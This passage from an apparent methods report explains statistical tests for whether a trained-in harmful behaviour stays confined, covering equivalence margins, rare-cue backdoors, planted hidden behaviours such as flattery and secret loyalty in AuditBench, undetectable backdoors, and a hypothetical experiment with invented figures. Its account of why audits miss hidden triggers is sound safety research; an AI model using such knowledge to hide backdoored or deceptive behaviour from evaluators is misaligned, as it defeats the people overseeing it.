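Suppose a defective model and a clean model each answer 100 off-target questions. The defective model gives three harmful answers and the clean model gives one. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 6. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a 5-point rise. A smaller study would have a wider interval and be even more likely to find no significant difference. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that distinguishing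 a 0.4% harm rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of containment:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, which is the largest change that would be acceptable.
2. Measure the change and calculate its 90% confidence interval.
3. Claim containment only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

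The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large.

Stating an equivalence margin in advance is still rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance. The timing matters because a small change in the margin can change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of MoE variants by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03.

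A real change can also fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points, so the models passed.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models get different verdicts on the same question. If that share is d, then

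n = d × ((1.645 + 1.282) / margin)²

questions give an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero. Singh's version has 0.842 in place of 1.282. That gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but both together only 60%. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a model differed on 17.66% of 1,000 maths problems, although their accuracy was only 0.58 points apart. For a margin of 2 points, Singh's version gives 2,730 problems and the formula above gives about 3,800.

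Even a sound equivalence result covers only the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with harmful answers, then tested whether the model would take resources or powers it did not need. After training on 75% harmful answers, the model reasoned step by step before replying, and its rate of aligned replies was within 3 points of the rate after training on correct answers alone. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned replies 30 points less often.

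### When no harmful answers appear

A containment test may produce no harmful answers at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n trials produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. That limit is 0.5% for 600 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. The same limit applies to the increase over the clean model's rate, because that rate can't be below zero.

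*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a common safety test with 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on the test, the upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of passing, and it would give about 1,000 harmful answers over a million similar prompts.

The rule counts only the harmful answers that the judge recognises. On a sample of answers known to be harmful, Kaplan's judge flagged 77%. With a judge like that, zero flagged answers in 600 would give a limit of about 0.65%, not 0.5%. Judges also flag some harmless answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine the two errors:

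judged rate = false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

They estimate the judge's hit and false-alarm rates from a small set of human labels, and make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Messing (2026) examined safety and ideology evaluations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and found that standard errors calculated without accounting for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

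### Repeated answers to the same questions

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many studies ask a few questions many times. The Nemotron experiment, for instance, got its 1,200 answers per model from 24 questions asked 50 times each. If a question draws a harmless answer once, it will probably do so again, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new question. The design effect measures the loss:

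design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for 50 answers is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,200 answers then give as much information as about 111 independent ones. If none of them is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 2.7%, compared with 0.25% if all 1,200 were treated as independent.

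More answers to the same questions would hardly help. With 24 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent answers cannot exceed 24/0.2 = 120. Asking 1,200 unrelated questions once each would avoid the problem, but paraphrases do not count as unrelated. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that, in a reading test with several questions on each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

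A correlation of 0.2 may be optimistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 in a study of which people language models mention by name, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured between 0.59 and 0.95 on programming problems. At 0.59, the 1,200 answers would be equivalent to 40 independent answers, and the limit would be 7.5%. Neither study measured harmful answers, which may have a different correlation.

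The figure of 2.7% is also approximate. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into a formula meant for independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which every question has its own rate of harmful answers. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 1.1%. But an evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no harmful answers. The correlation has to come from another model that shows the behaviour, or from a cautious assumption. In the extreme case, where each question produces harmful answers either always or never, 24 clean questions show only that fewer than about 12% of such questions produce them.

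### Several behaviours at once

Testing eight behaviours on five groups of prompts takes 40 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, at least one will look significant at the 5% level 87% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the results.

Equivalence tests need no such correction if the claim is that all 40 changes lie inside the margin. If that claim is false, at least one change lies outside the margin, and its test has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a contained defect may fail by chance. Eight independent tests that each have an 80% chance of passing will all pass only 17% of the time, so each test needs more data. A correction is needed if the evaluator reports only the behaviours that passed.

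Averaging the behaviours would reduce the number of tests, but it could hide a drop in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven behaviours did not change even though aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### Behaviour that needs a rare context

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a certain cue, and one prompt in 10,000 contains it. A sample of 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of not including the cue. A clean result would correctly put the average rate of harmful answers at no more than 0.1%, even though the rate on prompts with the cue is 100%. If a context makes up a share s of all prompts, the bound on the average implies only that the rate in that context is at most 0.1% divided by s, which rules out nothing when s is below 0.1%.

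Kaur points out that a clean result on one range of prompts puts no limit on the rate in another unless some further assumption links them. In one case of conditional misalignment, the poisoned-recipe model trained by Dubiński and colleagues gave 800 answers to the standard questions, and none were misaligned. The rule of three would suggest an upper limit of about 0.4%, but the rate on the fishing-trip question was 8.7%.

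Letting the model generate its own text is not much better than using random prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt in a small test produces the harmful output, even if it has not yet done so. It then uses the ten highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. With 900 prompts, 86% of its misuse forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of prompt as the test, so the ten highest values will not reflect the effect of a cue that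 is missing from the test.

### Searching for the worst case

Evaluators can search for inputs on which the defective model behaves much worse than the clean one, instead of sampling prompts at random. They can add cues from the training data, scale up the trained weights, or rank prompts by how similar their activations are to those of the training examples. One reproducible case is enough to show that the behaviour exists. But they have to run the clean model on the same prompts, because a long enough search can get a harmful answer from almost any model.

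A failed search is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often the same procedure finds a hidden behaviour that is really there. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. A real auditor would do worse, because nobody would know which guess was right. The success rate also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

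Kaur gives a formula for the weight of a failed search. It multiplies the odds that a hidden behaviour exists by

(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a search has a hit rate of 58% and no false alarms, finding nothing should lower an evaluator's probability that something is there from 50% to about 30%. Scanners for simple backdoors can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. At that hit rate, finding nothing would lower the probability from 50% to about 11%.

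These figures apply only to behaviours like the planted ones. The Microsoft scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. *ToxScreen* (2026) also recovered triggers, but did not test any that take more than a few tokens to describe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain learning methods no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

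The planted behaviours need checking too, since nobody can find a behaviour that training failed to implant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original model did.

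Kaur argues that a search with hundreds of prompts still counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. An independent repetition needs different people or a fresh start. Even then, two teams using the same methods may miss the same things.

### A worked experiment

The following experiment is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. It tests whether the effects of training bad medical advice into one expert of one layer stay within medicine.

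The model has 24 MoE layers with 64 experts each, and its router selects eight experts per token. The experimenters choose an expert in layer 12 that handles 15% of the tokens in medical text and 8% in other text. Nearly every prompt will therefore use this expert, so if they find no spread, it won't be because the expert went unused. They attach an adapter to the expert's three matrices and freeze everything else, including the router and attention. This avoids the problem with BadMoE, in which Wang and colleagues also trained attention adapters.

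#### Comparison runs

| Part trained | Training answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen expert | Bad medical advice | The defect |
| Chosen expert | Correct answers to the same questions | Removes the effect of training itself |
| Chosen expert | Odd but harmless answers | Removes the effect of unfamiliar data |
| Another expert in layer 12, used about as often | Bad advice; correct answers | Shows whether the choice of expert matters |
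| Whole network | Bad advice; correct answers | Shows whether the harm spreads without confinement |
| None | None | Shows how far clean training moves the model |

The experimenters save each model at many points in training and pick the checkpoint at which 40% of answers to new medical questions are harmful. They choose it before anyone sees an off-target result, and confirm the rate on a second set of medical questions. Each clean model stops at the same step as its harmful partner. If the single expert never reaches 40%, the experiment ends inconclusively. Further comparisons at 20% and 60% show whether the result depends on the rate of harmful medical answers.

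#### Questions and margin

Three of the five sets of questions lie at increasing distance from medicine in subject. The other two resemble the training data in theme or wording, in case the harm needs a cue:

- nutrition, fitness and pet care
- money, law and car repair
- programming and history
- general questions with a medical theme
- questions on any non-medical subject, worded and laid out like the training examples

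An answer counts as harmful if it shows any of the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues score separately. Clean models give harmful answers to about 0.5% of these questions, so a fall in one behaviour can offset only a small rise in another. The experimenters also report each behaviour separately, along with the number of incoherent answers. Because of Kaplan's result, they run the main test with reasoning off and a second test with it on.

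The margin is 1 percentage point in every set, relative to the clean model with the same expert trained. That might be acceptable for a research model, but a medical service with millions of users would need a much smaller margin. In a sample labelled by people, the judges flag 80% of the harmful answers and almost none of the harmless ones, so a judged change of 1 point corresponds to a true change of about 1.25 points.

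#### Questions and training runs needed

In a pilot, the harmful and clean models get different verdicts on 1.5% of questions. The formula for equivalence tests gives

0.015 × (2.927 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,285 questions per set

That is too few, because all five sets have to pass and training runs differ by chance. The experimenters therefore train every version with eight random seeds. They give each pair of harmful and clean models its own 500 questions from each set, or 4,000 per set in total, and ask each question once. Each pair yields one difference per set, and the experimenters compute each set's confidence interval from its eight differences. The variation among those differences reflects both the choice of questions and chance differences between training runs.

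The choice of questions should give each difference a standard deviation of √(0.015/500), or 0.55 points. Judging by the pilot, training adds another 0.4 points of standard deviation, which makes the combined figure 0.68 points. The average of eight differences then has a standard error of 0.24 points, and its 90% interval extends about 0.45 points on either side. If the true change is zero everywhere and the five sets are treated as independent, the chance that all five pass is about 84%.

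#### The independent search

A second team, with no part in the training, spends four weeks looking for non-medical contexts in which a model becomes much more harmful. It has the weights and training data, and receives 32 models without being told which is which:

- two with bad medical advice trained into the chosen expert
- twenty positive controls, whose harmful behaviour appears only with a cue
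- ten clean models

The experimenters have already confirmed that each positive control misbehaves when its cue is present. To report a finding, the team must describe a kind of prompt, and someone else then writes 300 new prompts that fit the description. The finding counts if the harm rate on these prompts is more than 5 percentage points above the clean model's, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Testing on new prompts prevents the team from presenting a few lucky hits as a pattern.

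#### Three possible results

The table gives the change in harmful answers in percentage points, with 90% intervals. All the figures are invented.

| | Supports containment | Refutes containment | Leaves it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition, fitness, pet care | +0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | +0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | +0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| Money, law, car repair | +0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) | +0.3 (−0.3 to 0.9) |
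| Programming, history | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| Medical theme | +0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | +7.5 (5.6 to 9.4) | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) |
| Wording of the training data | +0.3 (−0.2 to 0.8) | +0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | +0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) |
| Positive controls found by the search | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Harmful contexts found in the two models under test | None | Medical themes | None |

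In the first result, every interval lies inside the margin. The rise on nutrition, fitness and pet care is statistically significant, so a little harm spreads, but less than the margin. If the whole-network models, with the same 40% rate on medical questions, rise by 12 points on that set, then confining the training to one expert greatly reduced the spread. If the other expert in layer 12 gives the same result as the chosen one, the chosen expert is not special.

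The search adds weaker support. Its hit rate was 80% on the positive controls, and it produced no false alarms on the clean models. An evaluator who thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden harmful context should lower that to about 8%. But there were only 20 positive controls, so the true hit rate could be as low as 60%, which would leave the chance at about 15%.

The second result refutes containment even though four of the five sets pass, because the claim covered all five and the whole interval for questions with a medical theme lies above the margin. The experimenters could still claim containment only for non-medical themes, but they would need new data to test that claim, because they would have chosen the exclusion after seeing the result.

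In the third result, no change is significantly different from zero, but this doesn't show that the harm did not spread. Two intervals extend past the 1-point margin, so a larger rise remains possible. The search adds little evidence because it missed 13 of the 20 positive controls. Finding nothing would lower a 30% chance of a hidden context only to about 22%.

The intervals are wide mainly because training runs differ from one another, so adding questions would not narrow them much. Adding runs would, but if the true rise on nutrition, fitness and pet care is 0.7 points, it would take more than 50 pairs to bring that interval inside the margin. The experimenters also have to specify in the original plan when they may add runs and how the test will allow for the extra look at the data. Otherwise they could keep adding runs until the interval happened to fall inside the margin.
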